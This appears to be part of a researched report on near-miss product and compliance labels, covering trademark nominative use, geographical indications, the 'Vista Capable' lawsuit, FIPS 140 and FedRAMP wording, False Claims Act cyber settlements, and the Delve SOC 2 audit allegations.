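These questions explain why a seller can make some claims of compatibility and not others. Suppose a small company sells a charger that "works with Samsung Galaxy phones". The company could hardly tell buyers which phones the charger fits without naming them, and the phrase does not imply that Samsung had any part in the product. The company would have a weaker case if it printed Samsung's name across the box in Samsung's lettering, even if the charger fitted perfectly. In one case, the Sixth Circuit objected to a business that put a truck maker's marks in its web addresses and page backgrounds and imitated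 their distinctive fonts. Printing "Samsung approved" would be worse, unless Samsung had approved the charger.

The word linking a product to a protected name therefore matters. "For" and "works with" describe the seller's own product, while "approved" and "official" describe something the name's owner has done. Security University used both kinds of wording. It needed to name the CISSP exam to sell a course for it, but it is hard to see why it needed "Master CISSP" when it could have written "experienced, CISSP-certified instructor".

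These rules concern who makes or endorses a product. They would do little to stop a training company from writing "our course follows the CISSP syllabus, and ISC2 has no connection with us", even if the course followed the syllabus badly. To challenge that claim, ISC2 would have to rely on a separate part of the same statute, which covers advertising that misrepresents the nature or quality of the seller's goods or services.

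The ruling drew sharp criticism from lawyers who think sellers need more freedom to name other people's marks. In *International Information Systems Security Certification* (2016), a post on her blog, the trademark scholar Rebecca Tushnet complained that the court had made a bad test worse. She pointed to the factor on the quality of the goods, which counts against the defendant whether its goods are worse than the owner's or just as good. Eric Goldman's *Second Circuit Muddies The Trademark Nominative Use Doctrine* argues that people who name a mark for socially useful reasons need certainty and a cheap way to end a dispute, and that a longer list of factors gives them less of both. This seems right, because a small firm that receives a stern letter from a mark's owner cannot predict how a judge will weigh eleven factors.

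### "Style", "type" and little champagne

Darjeeling is a place name as well as a certification mark, and many countries separately protect such names as geographical indications, which identify a product as coming from a particular area. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property sets two levels of protection for these names. Article 22 covers all products, and Article 23 gives wines and spirits additional protection, as the Swiss Federal Office for Agriculture's *Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* explains.

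The general level of protection mainly concerns labels that mislead the public about where a product comes from. Article 23, reprinted in Wine Law on Reserve's *The TRIPS Agreement and the Wine Industry*, requires member countries to give interested parties a legal way to stop others from using a wine region's name for wine from elsewhere. This applies even if the label gives the true origin, translates the name, or adds an expression such as "kind", "type", "style" or "imitation".

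Nobody who reads the label "Rioja-style red wine, made in Chile" could think that the wine comes from Spain. That qualifier might protect the seller from liability under trademark law, but it makes no difference under Article 23 of TRIPS. A cheese maker who wrote "Roquefort-style cheese, made in Ohio" would be in a better position under TRIPS, because cheese has only the general level of protection and the label does not mislead anyone about the cheese's origin.

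European Union law goes beyond both levels by prohibiting the "evocation" of a protected name, meaning wording that brings the protected product to mind without using its name. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how far this prohibition extends in a case about tapas bars in Spain. The owner had called them Champanillo, Spanish for "little champagne", and advertised them with a picture of two champagne glasses full of a sparkling drink. An association of champagne producers sued. According to the opinion of an adviser to the Court of Justice, a commercial court in Barcelona rejected the claim because the name referred to bars, not a drink, and the bars did not sell champagne. On appeal, a higher court in Barcelona asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

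The EU judges answered in September 2021. *The Court specifies the conditions for the protection of products* (2021), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the test as whether the disputed name directly triggers an image of the protected product in the mind of an average European consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. The link must be clear and direct, but it may come from shared letters, a similar sound or look, or simply a related meaning. The protection extends to services such as bars, and the two products need not be similar. A link made by consumers in a single member state is enough. The judges left it to the court in Barcelona to decide whether "Champanillo" met this test.

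The champagne producers did not have to show that any customer had gone into a Champanillo bar expecting champagne. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, its adviser, whose opinion does not bind the judges, had said that evocation requires no likelihood of confusion, no competition between the two businesses and no intention to evoke the name. This follows from the law's purpose, which is partly to assure buyers of quality and partly to let producers who improve their product earn more from its reputation. A bar owner can benefit from that reputation without deceiving any customers. If producers had to prove confusion, they could not stop sellers who openly say they are imitating the product.

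*Scrutinizing the Expanding Scope of Geographical Indication Protection*, a critical study, points out that the rule can stop people from using dissimilar names, graphics and even product shapes, which is more than Article 23 requires. The study cites a dispute over Morbier, a French cheese with a dark stripe of ash through the middle, in which the stripe counted as an evocation. An updated EU regulation, in force since 13 May 2024, strengthens protection for names used online and for protected products used as ingredients, according to EU Reporter's *Protected Geographical Indication (PGI)*.

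### The "Windows Vista Capable" sticker

Microsoft owned the Windows name and wrote the weaker label itself, whereas ISC2 and the champagne producers had gone to court over wording they hadn't agreed to. In early 2006, nearly a year before it released its Windows Vista operating system, Microsoft allowed computer makers to put a "Windows Vista Capable" sticker on machines that still ran the older Windows XP. It had postponed Vista from March 2006 to early 2007 and feared that people would put off buying a computer until after the Christmas season, so it used the sticker to assure them that they didn't need to wait.

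Windows Vista came in four versions. A computer with only a "Vista Capable" sticker could generally run just the cheapest, Home Basic, as the Western District of Washington explained in *Kelley v. Microsoft Corporation* (2008). Home Basic lacked Aero, the new visual interface that Microsoft used to promote Vista. According to a later order from the same court, it also lacked the Premium version's media centre, file backup system and ability to make DVDs. Computers that could run the better versions carried a separate "Premium Ready" sticker. A buyer who saw only "Vista Capable" would have had to know about the other sticker to notice that it was missing.

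Microsoft at first required computers with the sticker to support a new type of graphics driver, the software through which an operating system controls the graphics hardware. In 2005 it refused Dell's request for an exception, and one employee wrote that "we NEED to hold the line here", according to Computerworld Australia's *Microsoft e-mails detail internal fight on 'Vista Capable'*. Microsoft dropped the requirement in late January 2006, which allowed computers with Intel's cheap 915 graphics chipset to qualify. The change pleased Intel and infuriated Hewlett-Packard.

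Microsoft's internal emails came out during the lawsuit. Jim Allchin, an executive, had written to colleagues that "we are going to be misleading customers with the Capable Program", because buyers would expect the machines to run Vista's core features. In February 2007, general manager John Kalkman wrote that "we lowered the requirement to help Intel make their quarterly earning", according to ZDNet Australia's *Microsoft 'Vista Capable' debacle points to Intel*. An Intel spokesman replied that Kalkman was not qualified to know about Intel's forecasts, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft e-mails reveal execs concerns Windows Vista launch*. Microsoft confirmed that the emails were authentic but denied wrongdoing, according to CRN's *VARs Vindicated By Microsoft Vista E-mails*.

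Microsoft could also show that it had publicly explained the difference. In a May 2006 press release, it advised customers who wanted the best experience to buy a Premium Ready computer, and it produced a website, brochures and shop displays with similar information. But the experience of the first two people to sue suggests that this may have helped little. Kenneth Hansen remembered seeing Vista marketing but knew only to look for a sticker with the word "Vista" on it, and Dianne Kelley had not noticed the sticker.

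Kelley's answer caused trouble for the whole case. She and Hansen wanted to sue on behalf of everyone in the United States who had bought a Vista Capable computer without the Premium Ready sticker. Under the consumer law of Washington state, where Microsoft is based, people who complain of a false statement must prove that they would not have suffered a loss without it. Judge Marsha Pechman reasoned that a court would have to ask each buyer whether they had seen the sticker, whether they knew how the versions differed, whether they wanted more than Home Basic, and whether they had chosen mainly on price. So many individual questions would make a class action about deception unworkable.

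In February 2008 Pechman nonetheless certified a class on a different theory, which the parties called price inflation. If the sticker had raised demand for the weaker computers, it would have inflated their prices, and every buyer would have overpaid, including people like Kelley, who never looked at the sticker. Courts in several other states had rejected similar arguments, but Pechman was not convinced that Washington's courts would, and she gave the buyers a chance to find evidence.

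The buyers did not find enough evidence. When Judge Pechman reviewed it a year later, their expert, the economist Keith Leffler, conceded that he could not work out how many people had bought a computer because of the sticker. He had not compared his theory with real computer prices or surveyed buyers. He relied largely on Microsoft documents about the programme's goals, and Pechman objected that this merely assumed the programme had worked. Computer makers and shops had also run holiday promotions, and Kelley had bought her Dell laptop at a $200 discount the day after Thanksgiving. Because the buyers could not separate the sticker's effect from that of such offers, they could not show that the sticker had cost them all money. In February 2009 Pechman decertified the class.

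The order did not decide the case in Microsoft's favour. The company had asked Pechman to rule that Home Basic could fairly be called Vista, but the judge replied that this missed the point. The question was whether the words "Vista Capable" had the capacity to deceive, and the emails raised serious doubt about that. Buyers could still sue individually, though this would probably cost them too much, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Vista Capable Suit Loses Class-Action Status* (2009).

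Lawyers then proposed two smaller classes, and Pechman refused both. In *Kelley v. Microsoft Corporation* (2010), the Ninth Circuit appeals court partly disagreed. It told the judge to reconsider the class of customers who had joined Microsoft's programme for a free or cheap upgrade and had received only Home Basic. The appeal judges thought these buyers had more in common, since they wanted from the programme largely what the sticker seemed to promise, a computer that could run "Vista". They did not require the judge to certify this class, and they upheld the refusal of the other, for buyers whose computers did not support the new graphics driver.

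### Judging each claim or banning the words

Lawmakers can regulate near-miss labels, including those on AI products, by having someone judge whether each claim is likely to confuse people or by banning certain wording outright.

Judging each claim separately leaves room for statements that are true and useful, such as which phones a charger fits, but it is slow, expensive and uncertain. ISC2 first complained in June 2010, and six years later no court had properly decided whether the adverts were likely to confuse anyone, although Security University said that it had stopped using the phrase. The Vista buyers had internal company emails that most consumers would never see, and they still could not prove their case as a group. Leffler estimated that upgrading all 19.4 million computers to run the premium versions would cost between $3.92 billion and $8.52 billion, a figure that Microsoft called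 absurd, according to Computerworld Australia's *Vista Capable case could cost Microsoft US$8.5B*. That is a few hundred dollars per buyer, which is too little to pay for a lawsuit.

This approach also puts honest sellers at a disadvantage against wealthy owners of protected names. A company may be entitled to name a standard or a rival's product and still drop the claim, because changing a brochure costs less than defending the claim in court.

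A specific ban is easier to enforce. Under Article 23, a wine merchant who sees a protected name next to the word "style" on a label knows there is a problem, and no one has to survey drinkers. But a ban also removes information that some buyers would want. Drinkers can tell from "Champagne-style" roughly what to expect from a sparkling wine made elsewhere, and without that term the producer has to find a less familiar description. This benefits established producers and hurts newcomers who can match their quality.

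A ban loses clarity when it is broad. The owner of the Champanillo bars could not have looked up whether the name was allowed, because the test depends on what comes into consumers' minds. Two levels of Spanish court and the EU's highest court had to consider the question. The evocation rule resembles the American approach in that respect, but judges look for a mental link instead of confusion, and a link is easier for the protected name's owner to prove.

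A ban also has to cover the right people. The rules on place names and trademarks protect a name against outsiders, so they would not have applied to a sticker that Microsoft had approved for its own brand. The EU's ban on self-made sustainability labels covers a company's own seal as well. A comparable rule for computers might have let Microsoft use "Vista Capable" only for machines that could run every version of Vista. That would have been simple to check in a shop, but it would also have kept the sticker off computers that could run Home Basic perfectly well, which may have been all some buyers wanted.

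## FIPS 140: "validated", "inside" and "compliant" security products

Microsoft defined "Vista Capable" itself and relaxed the meaning to help a supplier. Companies that sell encryption products to the US government have less freedom, because NIST defines the main terms and keeps a public register where buyers can check a claim. The rules belong to FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, which may be chips, software libraries or complete devices such as smart cards. The current version is FIPS 140-3, and many older products have certificates for its predecessor, FIPS 140-2.

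### From the laboratory to the register

NIST runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 are active, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a page the agency keeps up to date.

A vendor first hires and pays an independent, accredited laboratory. For a simple software module, the laboratory's work includes reviewing the source code, testing the encryption algorithms and examining how the module gets the random data from which it makes keys. Lawlor (2025), of the security firm Lightship Security, outlined these steps in a talk at a conference on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The laboratory then sends its results to the government with a signed letter recommending validation.

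NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows modules that have reached this stage. Vendors can keep their modules off the list, and being listed does not guarantee validation. According to NIST, the laboratory must pay a fee before a review can start, and the file then waits until a reviewer is available. The reviewer sends comments to the laboratory, sometimes over several rounds. If the module passes, the programme gives it a certificate number and adds it to the register.

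Each entry in the register gives the certificate's status, the exact version that passed and, where relevant, the operating environment. NIST's *Validated Modules* explains that a "historical" certificate is more than five years old or predates a change in the programme's rules. Federal agencies should not put such a module into a new system, but they may buy it for an old one. A vendor may not cite a "revoked" certificate at all. Even for active modules, NIST does not verify the product descriptions, which vendors write, and the standard has no requirements on who supplies a module's parts or who owns the suppliers.

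Outsiders can report a module that seems to break the rules. If the report is specific enough, NIST removes identifying details and forwards it to the laboratory that tested the module. The laboratory, which the vendor paid for the testing, therefore helps to judge a complaint about its own work. But the government programme also reviews the finding, can take the certificate off the active list, and investigates the laboratory's methods.

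### The official vocabulary

| Wording | What it tells the buyer | Certificate number |
|---|---|---|
| "FIPS 140-3 Validated" | This module passed laboratory testing and government review | Yes |
| "FIPS 140-3 Inside" | The product contains a validated module | Yes, for the module inside |
| "FIPS 140-3 compliant" | The vendor believes that the product meets the requirements | None for the product |
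| On the "in process" list | The laboratory has finished testing and the government has not yet decided | None yet |
| Algorithm certificate | One encryption method works as specified | A separate number, for the algorithm only |

Vendors can mislead buyers with an algorithm certificate because it is a real, numbered government document. NIST states that using an approved algorithm and having a certificate for it is not enough for a product to meet FIPS 140. A module must also meet other requirements, such as testing itself at start-up and being able to erase its keys.

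The FIPS 140 logo is a certification mark that belongs to NIST. Under NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases*, a vendor that prints the logo on packaging or a brochure must add "validated" or "Inside" and the certificate number. The vendor must first submit a form that names the certificates. The version of the form in NIST's *Guidelines for the use of the FIPS 140-2 logo* also requires the vendor to accept that NIST can withdraw permission. If somebody reports misuse, the programme asks the company to stop, and passes the case to NIST's lawyers if the company refuses.

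These rules have two weak points. The requirement to print a certificate number applies to uses of the logo, so a vendor that writes "FIPS 140-3 Inside" in plain text on its website may think it can omit the number. A loosely worded sentence in NIST's FAQ also allows vendors of "compliant" products to use the phrase "Inside". Since NIST elsewhere reserves "Inside" for products with a validated module, the sentence probably refers to products that contain one but have not been validated themselves. A vendor with no validated module could still quote it as permission.

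"Validated" can also become a near-miss label over time. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to historical status on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). The logo rules cover historical certificates as well as active ones, so a vendor can still print "FIPS 140-2 Validated" and a genuine certificate number on a product that agencies should no longer put into new systems. The buyer has to look up the number to learn that the certificate is historical.

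All these checks depend on NIST running a validation programme. NIST has no such programme for its AI framework, so a buyer who reads "aligned with NIST's AI framework" has no certificate number to ask for.

### A validated module in a badly written product

Validation does not cover how a product uses the module inside it. A hypothetical program called Larkfile stores patients' records for clinics and contains a validated module. Its packaging could truthfully read "FIPS 140-3 Inside" with the certificate number even if the program used the module badly.

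Larkfile uses the module in counter mode, an approved method of encryption. The module turns a secret key and a starting number into a stream of random-looking data and combines the stream with the record. The same key and starting number always give the same stream, so Larkfile must supply a new starting number for every record. Its programmers overlooked this, so Larkfile supplies zero each time.

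Real modules combine bits, but the problem is easier to see with decimal digits. Suppose the stream begins 7294, and the module adds each digit of the stream to the matching digit of the record and drops any tens. A patient born on 15 March has the record 0315, which becomes 7509. Another, born on 28 November, has the record 1128, which becomes 8312.

The first patient gets hold of the encrypted files. She subtracts her own birthday, 0315, from its encrypted form, 7509, digit by digit, and gets the stream, 7294. She subtracts 7294 from 8312 in the same way and gets 1128, the other patient's birthday. She did not need the key, and the module worked exactly as it had in the laboratory.

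A clinic that followed NIST's advice to buyers would not have caught this. NIST suggests asking the vendor for a signed letter stating that the product is or contains a validated module and that this module does all the product's encryption, and giving the module's certificate number. The buyer can then compare the letter with the register. This would expose a vendor that used the validated module for network traffic and an untested library for stored files, but Larkfile's maker could sign the letter honestly. To find the problem, somebody would have to examine Larkfile itself, which is outside the scope of FIPS 140.

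Certification also leaves out the system around a module. 808bits' blog post *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) says that no one examines access controls, key management or the people who hold the operator cards, among other things. It also recalls serious flaws in validated modules, including one caused by FIPS's required self-tests in a YubiKey, a small device for secure logins. It reports a sales engineer's remark that over 90% of one manufacturer's customers who bought FIPS-enabled hardware ran it with FIPS mode switched off. This is one person's remark about one manufacturer, but it shows how buyers could lose the certificate's coverage, which applies to a module only in its approved configuration. Even so, 808bits regards "no validation, no purchase" as a sensible minimum for buyers.

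### Who needs validation, and why vendors go without

For US federal agencies, the difference between "validated" and "compliant" determines whether they can use a product. An agency that decides it must encrypt information has to use a validated module. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated encryption as plain text, so an agency that relied on a product that was only "compliant" would be breaking the rules even if the encryption was excellent.

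Private companies can buy unvalidated encryption products unless a law or contract requires validation, and many defence contractors have such a contract. NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security controls for contractors that handle sensitive government information, has required them to protect that information with FIPS-validated encryption. Under the Defense Department's scoring method, a contractor lost three points for using unvalidated encryption and five for using none.

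A vendor that sells mostly to private customers may decide that validation is not worth the money. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validation can easily cost more than $200,000, including laboratory, consultant and NIST fees, and take 18 to 30 months. A large manufacturer can spread the cost over many sales, while a small one may have only a few federal customers to cover it.

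The waiting time is less certain. ABI Research, writing before the September 2026 deadline, estimated a wait of close to two years before a government review could begin. Records from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks modules through NIST's list, show shorter waits for at least some products. An Intel module appeared on the list on 7 June 2025, waited 250 days for a review and reached the final stage on 14 May 2026, after 341 days in total. A set of Fortinet wireless access points waited 183 days for a review. The reviewers and the laboratory then exchanged comments, and the product was still on the list after 348 days. Both totals exclude the laboratory's own testing, and two products are too few to give an average.

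Lawlor reported in October 2025 that the programme aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of that year and clear it by the middle of 2026, partly by reviewing simpler modules faster. He estimated that it had about 15 staff and had issued only seven validations over August and September. The list held 236 modules that September. According to sec-certs, it held 295 on 28 June 2026 (*FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) and 244 on 24 July. Some of these modules were already under review rather than queuing, but the programme was clearly still busy after its target date.

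Software changes while it waits for validation. In April 2025, OpenSSL 3.5 added encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, notes that the certificate for its FIPS component arrived about 19 months later, in November 2026. Customers may then have to wait for their own suppliers. If a manufacturer has built OpenSSL into its program, updating OpenSSL on the computer doesn't update the copy inside that program, so the customer needs a new version from the manufacturer. Of the 854 public FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst had collected by December 2026, only 23 covered either of the two main post-quantum methods.

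A certificate also covers only one exact version of a module, so when a vendor fixes a bug, the corrected version may not be validated. Customers then have to choose between the validated version and the corrected one. The vendor could honestly call the new version "compliant", especially if it had changed only a few lines of code.

A company that has never hired a laboratory can also call its product "compliant". A buyer can ask which laboratory tested the product, whether an earlier version has a certificate, and what has changed since. A vendor with good reasons for using the word should be able to answer quickly.

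### "Authorized", "certified" and "equivalent" cloud services

Agencies that rent cloud services look to FedRAMP, whose status labels used to mark stages. "Ready" meant an outside assessor had judged a service likely to succeed, "In Process" meant the provider was working towards approval with an agency, and "Authorized" meant the service had completed the full process. Since FedRAMP switched from "Authorization" to "Certification" in May 2026, buyers have had to understand both sets of terms.

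Announcements from that summer used both the older and newer wording. *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech* (Edwards, 2026), from late June, used the older "High Authorization" for a company that sells AI systems for homeland security. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026), from July, used the newer "Class C Certification" for a company whose software helps customers with compliance. "High" and "Class C" come from different scales, and "20x" is the name of FedRAMP's newer, more automated route. Vannevar obtained its authorisation through a partnership with Knox Systems. There is nothing wrong with that, but an agency should ask which parts of the system Knox runs and which parts Vannevar is responsible for.

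Defence contracts also use the word "equivalent". Under DFARS 252.204-7012, a standard Defense Department contract clause on cybersecurity, a contractor that stores sensitive defence information with an outside cloud provider must make sure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate baseline, the middle of its three traditional levels. The provider must also follow the department's rules on matters such as reporting attacks and preserving evidence. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* describes a case that arose under this clause.

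The clause allows a contractor to use a provider that FedRAMP has never approved, but for years it left the contractor to work out what counted as equivalent. In December 2023 the department settled the question with a memo requiring an assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor showing that the provider met every requirement in the baseline. "Equivalent" sounds weaker than "authorized", but in one respect it became the stricter standard, because FedRAMP could approve a provider that still had a list of problems to fix.

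### What the government does about false claims

The False Claims Act, a Civil War law, gives the US government a stronger remedy against false claims than buyers of Vista Capable computers had. It lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment. The law can apply to a company that bills for a contract while hiding that it has not met the contract's security requirements. Private citizens may sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, which gives employees who know about a problem a reason to report it.

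MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* sets out the facts for which the company accepted responsibility. From January 2018 to September 2022, it used an outside company to host its email without making sure that the host met security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. A legal analysis on JD Supra ties this admission to the same Defense Department clause. From January 2018 to February 2023, MORSECORP did not fully implement all the controls in SP 800-171, and until January 2021 it lacked the security plans that its contracts required.

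The company had also reported a badly wrong score. Contractors start with 110 points and lose one, three or five for each control they have not implemented, down to a minimum of -203. In January 2021 MORSECORP reported 104, a score consistent with a handful of minor gaps. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the real score was -142, meaning it had lost about four fifths of the possible points. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

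MORSECORP admitted these facts, but not that it had knowingly defrauded the government, which remained an allegation. Its admissions still make this the best-documented of the recent settlements. They also show how inaccurate a self-assessed score can be when nobody checks it, since the Defense Department had one on file for two and a half years that was off by 246 points.

The alleged claims in the case against Illumina, a biotechnology company, were closer to an ordinary product label. Illumina sold government agencies machines for reading DNA. According to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that the company had falsely claimed that the machines' software adhered to cybersecurity standards, including ones from ISO and NIST. It also alleged that the software had security weaknesses and that Illumina had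 no adequate programme for finding and fixing them. The settlement covered sales from February 2016 to September 2023.

Illumina paid $9.8 million in July 2025 to settle the case, with no finding of liability. The company denied the accusations and said it settled to avoid further cost and uncertainty, according to SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults*. That explanation is plausible, since companies often settle cases they think they could win, so the payment does not prove that the claim about standards was false. It does show that a seller can face a large bill for telling the government that a product "adheres to" a standard, even where no certificate is involved.

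The government has reached several similar settlements since.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Main allegation | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Missing controls, a wrong score and an unsuitable email host | Admitted the facts |
| Illumina | July 2025 | $9.8 million | False claims that software met ISO and NIST standards | Denied; no finding |
| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | Unmet security requirements in Navy contracts | Settled as allegations |
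| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2,042,518 | One network did not meet SP 800-171 | Settled as allegations |
| ILC | November 2026 | $13 million | Sensitive data in a cloud service without proper safeguards; missing security plans | No admission |
| Johnson Controls and two subsidiaries | 2026 | $5 million | Inadequate security plan and poor records of repairs | No finding |

The ILC case, which involves the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, is the closest match to MORSECORP. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports that their parent company, Ingersoll Rand, said it discovered the problem after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and fixed it by that October. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, calls the settlement the largest reported in the Justice Department's recent series of cybersecurity cases.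 Smoak's law firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in promoting such cases, but the amount is not in dispute.

Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) describes the LOGZONE case as a sign that the government is examining contractors' self-assessments more closely. The Honeywell case concerned a single network between April 2020 and December 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026). A company can therefore get into trouble over one part of its business while the rest meets the standard. The figures for Johnson Controls come from Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*, which draws on the Justice Department's announcement.

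Such cases have become more common. JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* dates nine of fifteen cybersecurity settlements to the 2025 fiscal year. Smaller suppliers now face them too. In December 2025 Swiss Automation, which makes precision parts for defence contractors, agreed to pay $421,234 over its failure to protect technical drawings.

Insiders exposed most of the larger cases. ILC's whistleblower was its former director of cybersecurity, and Illumina's had been a director responsible for products already on the market. Whistleblowers received between 17% and 20% of the MORSECORP, Illumina, Honeywell, ILC and Johnson Controls settlements, and the ILC whistleblower's share was $2.35 million. Whistleblowers matter more for SP 800-171 than they would for FIPS 140, because anyone can look up a FIPS 140 certificate number in the register and see whether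 it matches the product, while no outsider could have checked MORSECORP's controls that way.

The law also helps only where government money is at stake. A hospital that buys a "FIPS compliant" product with its own money can sue if the contract requires a validated module and the vendor supplies something else. If the contract says only "compliant", the hospital would have to show that the vendor did not believe its own claim, or that the word misled the hospital into expecting more.

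## SOC 2 reports and the Delve affair

A FIPS 140 certificate covers only a product's encryption. Companies that want to know more about a software supplier, such as who can open their files or how the supplier handles a break-in, usually ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The report contains an accounting firm's opinion on the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

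### What the accountant signs

The company being examined writes much of a SOC 2 report. The company describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. A certified public accountant (CPA) then tests the controls and adds the test procedures, the results and an overall opinion. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice-president, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that this work gives the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, and that state law allows only licensed CPAs to do it.

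A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report covers how well they worked over a period of time, according to Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2*. Suppose Brindle's maker promises to cancel a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the examiner would check that the company had a workable procedure for this on, say, 1 March. For a Type 2 report on March to August, the examiner would also pick some of the employees who left in those months and compare the date each one left with the date the company closed their account.

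Many companies display a SOC 2 badge on their websites or call themselves "SOC 2 certified". This is a misnomer, because a certificate means that its holder has met a fixed set of requirements. In a SOC 2 examination, the company chooses its own controls and which of the five areas to include, so one report may cover only security while another covers all five. Pawlicki objects to "certification" badges because they imply that every company has done the same things. "SOC 2 compliant" is also inaccurate, since examiners never use the term "compliance", as *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) notes.

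A company could avoid all these mistakes by writing "we have a SOC 2 Type 2 report on security for March to August". The claim would still give readers very little assurance if the accountant had signed without testing anything.

### A start-up that promised compliance in days

MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. The company went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches start-ups, and raised $32 million in July 2025 in a round led by Insight Partners. Its software was supposed to use AI to get clients through SOC 2 and similar checks in days. These checks usually take six to twelve months, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software.

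The fullest account of what clients received is *Delve*, by the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026), who worked for one client and compared notes with people at others. Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 and settled for $6,000. For that price it also promised an ISO 27001 security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. DeepDelver's company got an automated scan instead of the test.

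The software came with ready-made policies, ten default risks for the risk assessment and minutes of board meetings that had never taken place. Clients could accept all of it with a few clicks. They could also publish a "trust page" listing their security measures before they had done any work. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective customer false answers. The admission is embarrassing, which makes the account more believable, and it means at least one client knew some of its claims were false.

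In late December 2025, an unknown sender emailed hundreds of Delve's clients, warning that a public spreadsheet contained links to their confidential audit reports and alleging that Delve was producing the reports fraudulently. Kaushik replied that a document with links to draft reports had become public through human error. He called the other claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid.

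### The evidence in the leaked files

DeepDelver published the investigation in March 2026. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them included the same sentence about scanning devices for security threats. Later accounts, including WeMoral's, turned this into a claim of 493 nearly identical reports, which a text search for one sentence cannot support. Shared wording in a company's system description is also weak evidence of fraud, since many small software firms use similar tools and start from the same templates.

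The test results are much harder to explain. All 259 Type 2 reports in the leak contained the same procedures and conclusions. According to every report, the examiner could not test whether former customers' data was deleted, because no customer had left, or whether changes in key roles were announced, because there had been none. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than one in 500,000.

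One result didn't fit its control, which concerned insurance against cyberattacks. The examiner concluded that the control couldn't be tested because there had been no incidents. But a policy exists whether or not anyone has claimed on it, so an examiner could have tested the control by asking to see the policy. The sentence giving this conclusion appeared in all 259 reports, with the same word missing each time.

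Some of the drafts already contained test results and the auditor's final opinion, even though the clients had not yet described their company or signed anything. A template can reasonably list the tests an examiner plans to run, but it cannot contain honest results for a company the examiner hasn't looked at.

This evidence is weak because the files were drafts, as Kaushik pointed out. In principle, an auditor could have replaced the ready-made conclusions after doing real tests. DeepDelver alleges that the audit firms signed the text unchanged, and the drafts already included one firm's licence number. Settling the matter would require comparing the signed reports with the auditors' working papers.

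### What Delve denied and what it admitted

Delve's replies in this table come from IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), WeMoral and Observatorio Global, a university site that summarised a TechCrunch report.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Audit opinions | Delve wrote them before any auditor saw the evidence | Only independent, licensed auditors issue reports and opinions |
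| Evidence | Delve supplied invented minutes, tests and assessments | These were standard templates, meant as starting points |
| Choice of auditor | Two firms handled more than 99% of clients over six months | Clients can choose their auditor, and the firms in its network are widely used |
| Origin of the claims | Clients pooled what they had seen | A malicious actor bought the product under false pretences and took internal data |

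On 3 April 2026 the founders posted a video calling the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. But Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve promised to remove substandard audit firms from its network and offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests. Delve thus conceded that some of its auditors were not good enough, but not that it had invented evidence or written their opinions.

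Some clients decided to leave Delve without waiting for proof of the allegations against it. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, decided to use Delve's competitor Vanta and find its own auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the other clients that announced a move.

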